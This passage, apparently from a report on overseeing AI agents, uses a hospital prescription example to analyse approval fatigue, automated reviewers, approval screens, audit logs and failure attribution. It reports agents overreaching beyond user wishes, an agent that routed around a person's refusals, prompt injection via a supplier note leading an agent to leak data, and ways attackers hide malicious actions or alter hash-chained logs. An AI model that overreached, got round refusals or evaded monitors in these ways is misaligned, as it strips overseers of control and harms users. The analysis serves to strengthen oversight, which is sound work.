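The best shares of actions to escalate are also specific to this simulation. Escalating 64 per cent of 125 actions means 80 reviews, far more than 10 or 25. The extra reviews still help because even the most tired simulated reviewer catches 20 per cent of dangerous actions, while nobody catches those that the software lets through. A hospital shouldn't copy the 64 per cent figure, because its orders, software and staff are different.

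Turan used the same fatigue formula to simulate an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and 50 harmless actions before the malicious one, a policy that escalated 88 per cent of routine actions let the malicious action through 40 per cent of the time. A policy that escalated 26 per cent stopped it every time until the number of harmless actions reached about 100. A sudden rise in questions from one agent may therefore be a reason to pause that agent.

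### Dividing up 1,080 minutes

The hospital's pharmacists have 18 hours, or 1,080 minutes, which allows 54 seconds per order if they review every order. If software flags 300 orders for review, they can spend three minutes on each and have 180 minutes left, enough for the daily sample of 20 charts.

Suppose 12 of the 1,200 orders are harmful. The software flags 90 per cent of them, and pharmacists with three minutes per order catch 85 per cent of the harmful orders they see. The expected number caught is:

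12 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 9.18

Reviewing every order would do better only if pharmacists with 54 seconds caught more than 76.5 per cent of the harmful ones, which is 0.90 × 0.85. All of these rates are invented. The next section considers what human reviewers have caught in experiments. Changing the rates shows how much the choice depends on them:

| Harmful orders the software flags | Flagged harmful orders pharmacists catch | Caught out of 12 | Full review is better if hurried pharmacists catch more than |
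|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 9.2 | 76.5% |
| 70% | 85% | 7.1 | 59.5% |
| 90% | 70% | 7.6 | 63% |
| 95% | 95% | 10.8 | 90.3% |
| 25% | 85% | 2.6 | 21.3% |

The last row represents software that flags 300 orders at random. Pharmacists get more time per order, but the flags don't direct them to the harmful ones, so reviewing every order would almost certainly be better. The number of harmful orders doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes both results in the same proportion.

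Most flagged orders will be harmless even if the software works well. In the original example, the 300 flagged orders contain about 11 harmful ones and 289 false alarms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a low rate of false alarms can overwhelm reviewers when most actions are harmless. Here the software flags 24 per cent of the harmless orders. If better rules reduced that to 10 per cent and still flagged the same harmful orders, the queue would shrink to about 130 orders. The pharmacists could then spend almost seven minutes on each without increasing their total review time.

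The daily sample can help find harmful orders that the software missed, but only slowly. About 1.2 of the 900 unflagged orders each day would be harmful, so a random sample of 20 would include one about once every 37 days. The hospital therefore could not quickly tell whether the software was flagging 90 per cent of harmful orders.

### Orders don't arrive evenly

Having enough minutes in the day does not guarantee a prompt answer, because flagged orders may arrive in bursts. Besanson estimates the delay with a standard formula for queues:

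W = P ÷ (cμ − λ)

W is the average wait before a review starts, P is the chance that a new request has to wait, c is the number of reviewers, μ is the number of requests each reviewer can handle per hour, and λ is the number of requests that arrive per hour. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that review times vary.

The 300 flagged orders arrive at an average of 37.5 an hour, and a pharmacist who takes three minutes on average can review 20 an hour. With three pharmacists reviewing, the average wait is about one minute. With two, it is about 22 minutes. If flagged orders rise by 5 per cent, to 315, the average wait with two pharmacists increases to about 94 minutes. These are long-run averages, and a queue that starts empty each morning may not grow that long in one day. Still, two pharmacists may fall far behind even though they can review 40 orders an hour, slightly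 more than the average number arriving.

Besanson compares the wait with the time during which an action can still be undone. That is the right limit for an action already under way, but for a drug order on hold, the more useful limit is how long the patient can wait. With the 600-second limit from his purchasing example, the hospital would refuse many orders before any pharmacist had seen them.

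The escalation rules and the staff rota therefore have to be planned together. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each person's review load and tracking how long requests wait, how long each review takes and how many approvals each reviewer gives per hour. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. In the prescription service, the coordinator could delay starting renewals for patients who still have two weeks of tablets, so that the pharmacists can deal with those about to run out.

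## Getting a careful decision from the reviewer

The example in the previous section assumed that pharmacists would catch 85 per cent of the harmful orders they saw. Participants in experiments on approving agents' actions did worse than that, in one case far worse. Approval fatigue and automation bias overlap here. Approval fatigue sets in when someone has answered so many similar requests that they stop examining them. Automation bias is the assumption that the machine is probably right, and it can affect even someone who is still fresh. Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may do little about automation bias.

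### One dangerous command in a long session

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. For a long time, it asked the user's permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for replacing most of these requests with an automated reviewer, a model that decides in the person's place. Anthropic sells the product and gains if customers let it run for longer, so it has a commercial interest in what the evidence shows.

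The main experiment used 1,053 paid professional testers, whom a research vendor recruited for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew that they were under evaluation, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ever ran.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated reviewer. Its published totals imply the following breakdown:

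| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the commands and the automated reviewer caught 89 per cent. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent, so the testers would have added very little. The testers caught 15 per cent of the commands that the automated reviewer blocked but only 5 per cent of those it allowed, which suggests that some harmful commands are hard for both to detect.

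Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain the decline, but not why they missed 83 per cent near the start. The most exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation caught 20 per cent, more than these testers did early in a session. The size of the decline is uncertain because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command. Testers who clicked quickly would have reached 50 requests sooner, so some of the difference could come from careless testers rather than tired ones.

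Anthropic also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission requests. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, since most requests are harmless and a careful person would approve nearly all of them too. It is more worrying that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

In real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Also, a model graded the harm.

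### Standing rules that lead to more questions

If people answer repeated questions badly, one alternative is to let them decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through a day of emails, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants used one of three arrangements:

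| Arrangement | How it worked | Average questions per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-action approval | The person decided on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Automated reviewer | A model allowed eight actions and sent ten to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | The person chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information | 10.9 | 39.6% |

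After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 8.1 to 32.1. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer arrangement, but that difference was not reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. More than half of the standing-rules group joined in a later recruitment round that filled only that group. This doesn't seem to explain the result, because the gap with per-action approval was 25 points among the people recruited first.

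Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. These rules returned 199 overreach actions to the participants, who approved 133 of them, while "allow" rules let through only 15 overreach actions. Every action that involved private information was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach. Still, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for these actions. They couldn't have known this when they set the rule, and deciding case by case must have seemed sensible.

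People with standing rules approved 67 per cent of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent under per-action approval. Part of this gap arises because those most opposed to an action could choose "never" and would not be asked about it again. That can't explain the whole gap, because the overall blocking rate was still lower with standing rules, even though it counts the "never" rules. People may have felt protected already because they had set a rule, but the experiment cannot establish why they approved more. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so a hospital should not judge its approval system by asking pharmacists whether they feel in control.

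The automated reviewer in this experiment could not block actions. It correctly sent all seven overreach actions to people, who then approved 46 per cent of them. If it had blocked everything it escalated, it would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the 11 actions that the user needed.

### Why one group caught far more than the other

People acting alone blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach in Yan's experiment but only 14 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's. The number and mix of requests probably explain some of the difference. Yan's participants made at most 18 decisions, seven of which concerned overreach, so they were often reminded that the agent could go wrong. Anthropic's testers might approve dozens of harmless commands before they saw a dangerous one.

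Yan also described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient, whereas the testers saw commands, which even people who work with software can find hard to interpret.

The two studies also measured different kinds of harm. A command that destroys files is bad for almost anyone, but some people would welcome a lounge pass. Under per-action approval, 88 per cent of participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Yan counts this as a failure to block overreach, but the participants may have liked the idea. A model can detect that the call was not part of the task, but the user has to decide whether it is welcome.

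Neither experiment put anyone's own money or files at risk, and neither involved professionals responsible for patients' safety, so the hospital has no measured catch rate for its pharmacists. If they caught 60 per cent rather than 85 per cent of the harmful orders they saw, the expected number caught in the earlier example would fall from 9.2 to about 6.5 out of 12. At 13.6 per cent, it would be about 1.5.

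### What a permission request leaves out

Even an attentive reviewer needs the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without being asked, and in 31, the approval request gave too little information for a good decision. Some reports had both problems. People post such reports when something goes wrong, so the numbers help explain failures but do not measure how common they are.

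Usually, the problem was that the request showed a command but not its effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is inside. Likewise, a request to build a program might not show that one of its components will copy the user's login key. Making the request longer doesn't solve this. In one of Zhong and colleagues' examples, the agent had to replace one word in a file and asked for approval of a dense script that also checked for errors and searched the file afterwards. The reviewer needed to know only which file would change and how.

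Time pressure adds to the problem of poor requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the permissions questions, just under half said they read requests carefully, a third skimmed them and a fifth approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These are self-reports, so respondents may have overstated their care. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said that with three hours to deliver, they would not read anything.

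Most respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and at requests they did not expect. This is reasonable, but it only works when a request looks risky. A harmful drug order that looks like the previous 40 will get the same quick glance.

Salerno and colleagues recommend stating whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when recovery would be difficult. They also warn software makers against treating repeated approvals as a preference, since people may have clicked "allow" because they were tired. This is in tension with Yan's suggestion to turn repeated approvals for the same recipient into a narrower standing rule. Yan would ask the user to confirm the new rule, which helps, but a tired person can approve that request without thinking too. In the hospital, the chief pharmacist should review a sample of the past orders before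 making any such rule.

### Approving an outcome

A request can be accurate and the action still wrong because of what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A malicious note from a supplier leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

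Their remedy is consequence-oriented approval, which has four parts. First, the screen quotes the user's original restriction word for word. Second, it shows the exact action and recipient, taken from the software's records instead of the agent's description. Third, it combines the action with the relevant history in a single statement, in this case that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Fourth, it links each claim to the events behind it and marks any missing evidence. The screen does not label the action a violation, because that is for the reviewer to decide.

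Hossain and colleagues tested this screen design against three others with 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen contained | Violating requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
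| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts as the full log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving reviewers the facts. The benefit of organising them around the consequence is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It saved about five seconds per decision. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, reviewers approved seven out of 30 with each screen, so one sentence may not be enough to explain a long chain.

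Better screens also made people refuse more legitimate requests. In the earlier example, the pharmacists receive 300 flagged orders a day, about 11 of them harmful. If the rates in the table carried over, moving from the short description to the consequence screen would stop about three more harmful orders a day and hold up about 17 more good ones. That is probably worthwhile if someone rechecks refused orders the same day. But half the requests the volunteers saw were violations, and pharmacists who see one in 27 might be less suspicious. Twelve decisions are also too few to test fatigue.

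The consequence statement creates its own risk of automation bias, because a reviewer who learns to rely on it may accept one that is confidently worded but wrong. Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice such errors. In a separate test, their monitoring software detected 89 per cent of violations. When some events were missing from its records, its detection rate for violations that depended on earlier steps fell from 86 to 64 per cent.

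### Approving a plan or a batch

Another way to give people context is to ask them to approve a whole plan at once. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents but only 3 per cent of single permission requests. This suggests that people think harder about plans, but they may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the figures do not show that they catch more of the dangerous ones.

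Plan review would be pointless for ordinary renewals, since all 1,200 follow the same few steps. It would be more useful if the hospital had to move 200 patients to a different brand of tablet. A pharmacist could spend half an hour considering which patients to include, how to convert the doses and what to do about allergies. Software would then have to compare every order with the approved plan and hold any that differed from it, because approving a plan doesn't ensure that the agents follow it.

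The review can also come at the end. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user has seen them all and accepted or discarded them. Reading a secret can't be undone, so the software still asks the user before the agent reads one. On 112 routine tasks, it asked an average of 0.4 questions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code without it. A program answered these questions in the tests, so the result shows that the design interrupts people less but doesn't show whether they make better decisions.

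Zhong and colleagues also gave the agent 11 tasks in which a routine command caused hidden damage. After seeing a summary of the changes, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as a normal part of the job, leaving them for the user to find. The cases left for a person may therefore be the ones that look most plausible.

The pharmacy's queue could serve the same purpose as the separate file area, with pharmacists reviewing the orders in groups before the courier arrives. They would see patterns they would miss when reviewing one order at a time, such as ten patients with the same unlikely dose. But a single button that approved 40 orders would bring back the problem of fatigue. Catching an early mistake before other steps build on it also helps. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment by Jieyu Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants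 preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end.

### A request assembled by four agents

A patient takes methotrexate once a week for arthritis. The coordinator treats the prescription renewal as routine, and the record reader fetches the medication list and the latest blood count. The interaction checker compares methotrexate with the list and finds no problem. The order writer prepares an order for 12 weeks' supply. But on Monday an out-of-hours clinic sent a letter saying it had prescribed trimethoprim, an antibiotic that can make methotrexate dangerously toxic. Nobody has updated the list, and none of the agents has opened the letter.

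A poor approval request might read:

> The order writer wants to submit a renewal. Patient 20817, methotrexate 2.5 mg, quantity 48. Interaction check passed. Confidence 96%. Approve or deny?

Every fact in the request could be correct, but "passed" hides that the check covered only an outdated list, and an agent's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. The request also leaves out that the patient takes the drug weekly, the detail most likely to prevent a fatal mistake.

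A better request would look like this:

| Part | What the pharmacist reads |
|---|---|
| Proposed order | Methotrexate 10 mg (four 2.5 mg tablets) once a week, for 12 weeks |
| Doctor's instruction | "Renew if a blood count from the last 12 weeks is normal." |
| If you approve | The patient will receive 48 tablets. The interaction check covered only the medication list, which staff last updated five weeks ago. |
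| Evidence | Blood count from nine weeks ago, normal [open]. Medication list [open]. |
| Not checked | A letter from the out-of-hours clinic arrived on Monday. No agent has opened it [open]. |
| Undoing it | Staff can cancel the order until the courier collects it at 15:00. After that, they would have to reach the patient before the next dose. |
| If you wait | The patient has enough tablets for two more weeks. |
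| Choices | Approve this order; hold it and read the letter; reject this order; stop all renewals of this drug for this patient until a doctor reviews them |

The software can produce this by comparing dates and checking which documents the agents opened, without understanding the letter. It should take these facts from the hospital's systems, not from the order writer, and put them into a fixed form. The pharmacist can open the letter, see the word "trimethoprim" and hold the order within the three minutes available.

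The last two choices matter because an agent may respond to a refusal by trying something else. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. As before, a rejection covers any repeat request for the same renewal, such as one for 24 tablets instead of 48. The last choice also stops the order writer from asking again when the next supply is due.

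The hospital could also make the record reader open every recent letter before an order reaches a person. That would help, but the record reader could misread a letter, so the pharmacist would still need the link. The "not checked" row should list only documents that could be relevant to the drug. If it listed 15 appointment reminders every time, pharmacists would soon stop reading it.

### An automated reviewer in the pharmacist's place

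An automated reviewer does not get tired, and in Anthropic's experiment it caught as many dangerous commands late in a session as early on. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which the reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. The agent therefore could not argue the reviewer into approving an action, and malicious instructions in a document could not reach the reviewer directly.

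It worked in two stages. A quick filter leaned towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsidered anything the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. If these rates applied to the prescription service's 6,000 daily tool calls and each false block took a pharmacist two minutes, false blocks would take 17 of the 18 hours available for review with the filter alone, and about 48 minutes with both stages.

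The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic had collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they were all actions that people or later checks had caught.

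In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked for some proposed code changes to be tidied up had not agreed to overwriting the project's history. The hospital's reviewer could make the same mistake by treating "renew my usual tablets" as a request for a drug the patient stopped taking in March.

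Hiding information from the reviewer also has drawbacks. If an agent cancels a job by its number, the reviewer can't tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. An automated reviewer of this kind would never see the clinic's letter about trimethoprim. Giving it access to the letter would let anyone who can add text to a patient's chart try to manipulate the reviewer.

When the coordinator hands a task to the order writer, a reviewer watching the order writer sees the instruction as the user's own request, even if the coordinator invented it. Anthropic's system therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it is still clear whether the user asked for it. It checks again when the result comes back, but then it only adds a warning.

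Several automated reviewers may share the same blind spot, especially if they use the same model. Kaddour and colleagues' agents were poor judges of work by the same model. The commands missed by both sides in Anthropic's experiment suggest that people share blind spots too. But three pharmacists will not all overlook the same thing every time, whereas a model that ignores letters from outside clinics will ignore them on every order until someone notices.

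Outside testing has been limited. Apollo Research worked with Anthropic on attacks against the reviewer and helped to reduce the share of attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent. Both figures come from artificial attacks, not ordinary work. Yan reports that Ji and colleagues tested the auto mode with deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed some actions that went too far.

### Keeping the pharmacist

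Evidence from coding suggests that the automated reviewer is better at detecting problems than a person who clicks through requests. But Anthropic concedes that the automated reviewer is arguably a step backwards for someone who examines every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The hospital has further reasons to have a pharmacist review some orders, even if software detects more of the errors.

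Approving an order involves more than spotting mistakes. Even when there is no error to find, someone may have to decide whether a patient should accept more side effects for better control of their arthritis. A pharmacist can also get information that isn't in any record. For example, the quickest way to find out whether a patient has started an antibiotic is to phone and ask.

A pharmacist can also be held to account. One who releases a fatal order could lose their licence and have to explain the decision to the family. If an automated reviewer releases it, the hospital, the supplier and the person who set the threshold can each blame the others. Naming an owner for the reviewer settles who is accountable, but the owner will not have examined that patient's order. For some drugs, professional rules or the law will require a person to decide anyway.

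These arguments fail if the pharmacist has only 11 seconds to review an order and press a button. The hospital would then have someone to blame, and would wrongly believe that somebody had checked the order. It would be more honest for the hospital to let software release routine blood-pressure tablets, to record that no person reviewed them, and to use the time saved to check methotrexate orders.

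Automated review can still support the pharmacist if, like the model-based checks described earlier, it can only add restrictions. For the methotrexate renewal, it might flag that the quantity was wrong for a weekly dose. It should not display a green tick when it finds no problems, because a pharmacist who sees one may see no need to open the letter.

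## Keeping records that show who was responsible

Suppose a pharmacist approved the methotrexate renewal without opening the out-of-hours clinic's letter, and the patient became seriously ill from taking it with trimethoprim. The hospital would have to find out what happened, under whose authority, and who could have prevented it. Each question needs different evidence. The pharmacy's log could prove that the order writer submitted an order for 48 tablets at 10:42, and the delegation chain would show which pharmacist's authority the order writer used. Neither would show whether anyone who could have stopped the order had a reason to do so.

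*AGL-1* describes a similar problem in customer support. An agent might apply an outdated policy, use a tool with wider permissions than the employee it works for has, or skip an approval, even though the model followed its instructions exactly. If separate systems log the documents, the tools and the approvals, investigators may be unable to reconstruct the failure.

### An evidence record for one order

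Programmers write logs mainly to find faults, so each program records whatever its developers thought useful. Tallam proposes an evidence record with the same fields for every decision:

e(a) = ⟨Π, D(a), C, R, χ, μ⟩

The record of an action *a* contains the full delegation chain (Π), the control plane's decision (D(a)) and the policy clauses behind it (C), and it shows whether each enforcing plane carried out its part (R). It also contains identifiers that link it to other records (χ) and a cryptographic seal (μ). Nobody edits a sealed record, so a correction is a new record that refers to the old one.

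These fields cover what happened and under whose authority, but not what the reviewer saw. A sample log in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) has the same gap. The log comes from an agent that writes emails, and it shows who had to approve the email, through which channel, and why the software asked when it did. It also includes part of a change the person requested, but not the draft under review.

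With the missing fields added, the record of the methotrexate order might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | Request 4471, step 4; follows step 3 |
| Action | Order 48 methotrexate 2.5 mg tablets for patient 20817 |
| Authority | Pharmacist A → coordinator → order writer; renew ordinary drugs until 13:00 |
| Software | Versions of the order writer, its model and its instructions |
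| Rule | High-risk drugs, version 12: hold for a pharmacist |
| Accountable owner | Chief pharmacist |
| Sources read | Medication list, last updated five weeks earlier; blood count from nine weeks earlier |
| Shown to the reviewer | Screen version 3: "Interaction check passed. Confidence 96%." |
| Decision | Pharmacist B approved at 10:41, 11 seconds after opening the request |
| Power to stop it | The order could not proceed without approval; staff could cancel it until 15:00 |
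| Outcome | Pharmacy accepted the order at 10:42; courier collected it at 15:00 |
| Seal | Signature and the previous record's hash |

The version numbers matter because the hospital will probably change the screen after the accident. If an investigator opened the old request on the new screen, it might display "Not checked: letter from the out-of-hours clinic", and Pharmacist B would look careless for ignoring a warning that the old screen didn't show.

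The list of sources shows only what the agents read. The investigator has to compare it with everything that was in the patient's chart at 10:41 to discover that they missed a letter. *AGL-1* would also record each search, who made it, the version of every source it returned and why the software allowed access.

### Joining the agents' records

The order is one of five steps that different agents carried out. To join their records, the control plane gives the patient's request a trace identifier, here 4471, and attaches it to everything done for that request. Each record also names the step before it:

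| Step | Follows | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Coordinator | Accepted the request and assigned the work |
| 2 | 1 | Record reader | Read the medication list and blood count |
| 3 | 2 | Interaction checker | Compared methotrexate with the list |
| 4 | 3 | Order writer | Submitted the order |
| 5 | 4 | Messenger | Told the patient that the tablets were on their way |

A search for 4471 returns all five records, even if they are in different systems. The links also show their order when the systems' clocks differ. The control plane should assign the identifier, because an agent could leave it out or attach its work to the wrong request.

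The links can also reveal a missing record. If step 3 disappeared, step 4 would still refer to it, so the investigator would know a record was missing rather than conclude that nobody had checked for interactions. Tallam requires that incomplete records still allow investigators to set limits on what the agents could have done. In tests on 1,000 simulated workflows, the reconstruction never ruled out an action that had taken place. A second result is harder to interpret, because the paper reports as a success that the reconstruction "never shrank", although by Tallam's definition the range of possible actions should narrow as more records become available.

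### How a hash chain reveals changes

Someone who wanted to hide a mistake might alter the records. A hash function makes this easier to detect by turning any text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and finding another text with the same hash is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

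h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to three characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:40 Order writer proposes 48 tablets | – | 7c1 |
| 2 | 10:41 Pharmacist B approves | 7c1 | a94 |
| 3 | 10:42 Pharmacy accepts the order | a94 | e30 |

If someone changes "Pharmacist B" to "Pharmacist C", the hash of entry 2 might become 5d8. Entry 3 still contains a94, so the two no longer match. Deleting entry 2 also leaves entry 3 with a hash that matches nothing. But if someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain.

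Tallam's tests show this weakness. In 2,000 trials that each deleted one random record, the chain alone revealed 88.2 per cent of the deletions and missed those that removed the last record. Adding a periodic signed statement of the latest hash raised detection to 100 per cent. The 88.2 per cent figure mostly reflects the length of the test logs. If only the last record can vanish unnoticed, a miss rate of 11.8 per cent implies logs of about eight or nine records. In a log of 1,200 orders, random deletion would almost never hit the last record, but a person hiding a mistake that had just happened would choose it.

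Someone who controls the whole log can also change entry 2 and recalculate every later hash. The new chain is consistent, but its last hash might be b17 instead of e30. Only a person with an outside copy of e30 can detect the change, so the hospital could send the latest hash to another organisation every ten minutes. At one order every 24 seconds, an attacker could still rewrite up to 25 order records undetected between copies. Signing each record also helps, unless the attacker has the signing key.

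Even a perfect chain can contain false entries. If the interaction checker wrongly records that it searched the clinic's letters, the chain protects that entry like any other. The chain also can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, such as an order that reached the pharmacy without passing through the control plane. To find such orders, the hospital has to compare the log with the pharmacy's own list, as described earlier.

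### Approval records that work across systems

An organisation may run agents on several platforms, and the same action can look different on each. In *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, Wang (2026) gives the example of publishing data, which may appear as a typed command on one platform and a tool call on another. He proposes a portable certificate for each action, so that an approval still makes sense outside the system that produced it.

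The software builds the certificate at five checkpoints. It decides whether the action is admissible, opens a record, saves the assumptions behind the action, waits for approval if necessary and records the outcome. The certificate names who requested the action, who owns the policy and the platform, who had final authority and anyone who approved the action. Blocked actions get a certificate too. If one pharmacist had refused the methotrexate order on Monday, an investigator could see that refusal next to Tuesday's approval.

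The certificate also states how much control the approval process had:

| Class | What it means |
|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The control plane, or a governor attached to it, could stop the action before it had any effect |
| Delegated runtime control | Another governor enforced the decision |
| Runtime controlled | The action finished under the platform's control, with no firm review gate |
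| Observe only | The evidence arrived afterwards, so the control plane could not be relied on to stop the action |

Without this field, a click that released an order and a click that acknowledged a finished one could both appear as "approved".

Wang tested an implementation on 96 traces, made by replaying 24 scenarios on four types of platform. The software obtained about half of the receipts it expected from the platforms, a completeness score of 0.516. Some gaps were unavoidable because the set deliberately included platforms that report actions only afterwards. When Wang removed the part that protects the certificate's integrity, every decision stayed the same, but the rate of complete proof fell from 100 to 70.8 per cent. A system can therefore make the right decisions and still keep poor evidence of them. Wang, who writes from a company address, has not published the scenarios, so others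 cannot check the results.

### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Even with complete records, finding where things went wrong is hard. An ordinary program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, but an agent may continue after a bad decision whose effects appear many steps later (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026).

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a method can identify the responsible agent and the decisive step from the log of a failed run. A step is decisive if correcting it would have made the run succeed, and if there are several, the earliest one counts. Some of the logs come from automatically generated teams of agents and others from a hand-built system.

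Two papers from October 2026 report some of the best results since. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) examines how each agent used the information it received. A model first estimates which earlier steps each step relied on. It then checks whether the receiving agent used that information faithfully, introduced an error, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Finally, it reads the whole log with these findings and picks the decisive step. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small model on the internal signals a language model produces as it reads the log.

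| Logs | Guo and colleagues: right agent | Guo and colleagues: right step | Jin and colleagues: right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 54.0% | 45.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro | 59.2–84.0% | 56.6–80.9% | 91.4% |

The ranges cover three types of multi-agent system. The two papers' results are only roughly comparable. Both papers also tried simply giving a model the whole log and asking it to identify the decisive step. On the generated teams, this method scored 50 per cent with Guo and colleagues' model but at most 27 per cent with the models Jin and colleagues used.

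The 91.4 per cent figure warrants particular caution. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a certain point and then inserting an error. Jin and colleagues trained on other runs from the same benchmark, and accuracy was half that or less on Who&When, where they trained on a different dataset. Inserted errors can also leave clues. Guo and colleagues found leftover data that revealed the inserted step in 636 of the 811 runs from one system, and removed that data before testing.

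On the hand-built system, the best of these methods picks the wrong step about two times in three. That is too unreliable for assigning blame, but it may still help an investigator decide where to look. On one part of the benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), Jin and colleagues' method ranked the correct step first 36 per cent of the time and in its top five 78 per cent of the time. The prescription service follows the same five steps every day, so its failures may be easier to trace, though nobody has tested this.

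Some failures also have no single correct attribution. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore builds its benchmark around several expert perspectives. In the methotrexate case, the record reader could have opened the letter, the interaction checker could have asked for a newer list, and the pharmacist could have read the letter before approving. Choosing the earliest of these is a convention for scoring tests and does not settle who was most at fault.

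People can agree closely on a narrower question. *Verifying the Verifiers* examined whether failures on a software benchmark were due to the agent or to a defect in the task. Human annotators reached an agreement of 0.929 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect. The best automated judge, which could run the code itself, reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's mistakes to the task. In a hospital, a judge with this bias might too often attribute an agent's mistakes to unclear instructions from the doctor.

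### Why an agent's explanation is weak evidence

Asking the order writer why it submitted the order would be simpler, but its answer may be only a plausible account of what led to the action. A language model generates an explanation as text, just as it generates everything else. The same limitation applies to the reasoning traces that Cheng and colleagues include in their framework's journal of an agent's decisions, though these can provide useful leads.

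Guo and colleagues describe a run in which a program correctly identified Braintree and Honolulu as the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. An agent is unlikely to report its own misreading as its reason, but an investigator can find the error by comparing what the agent received with what it passed on.

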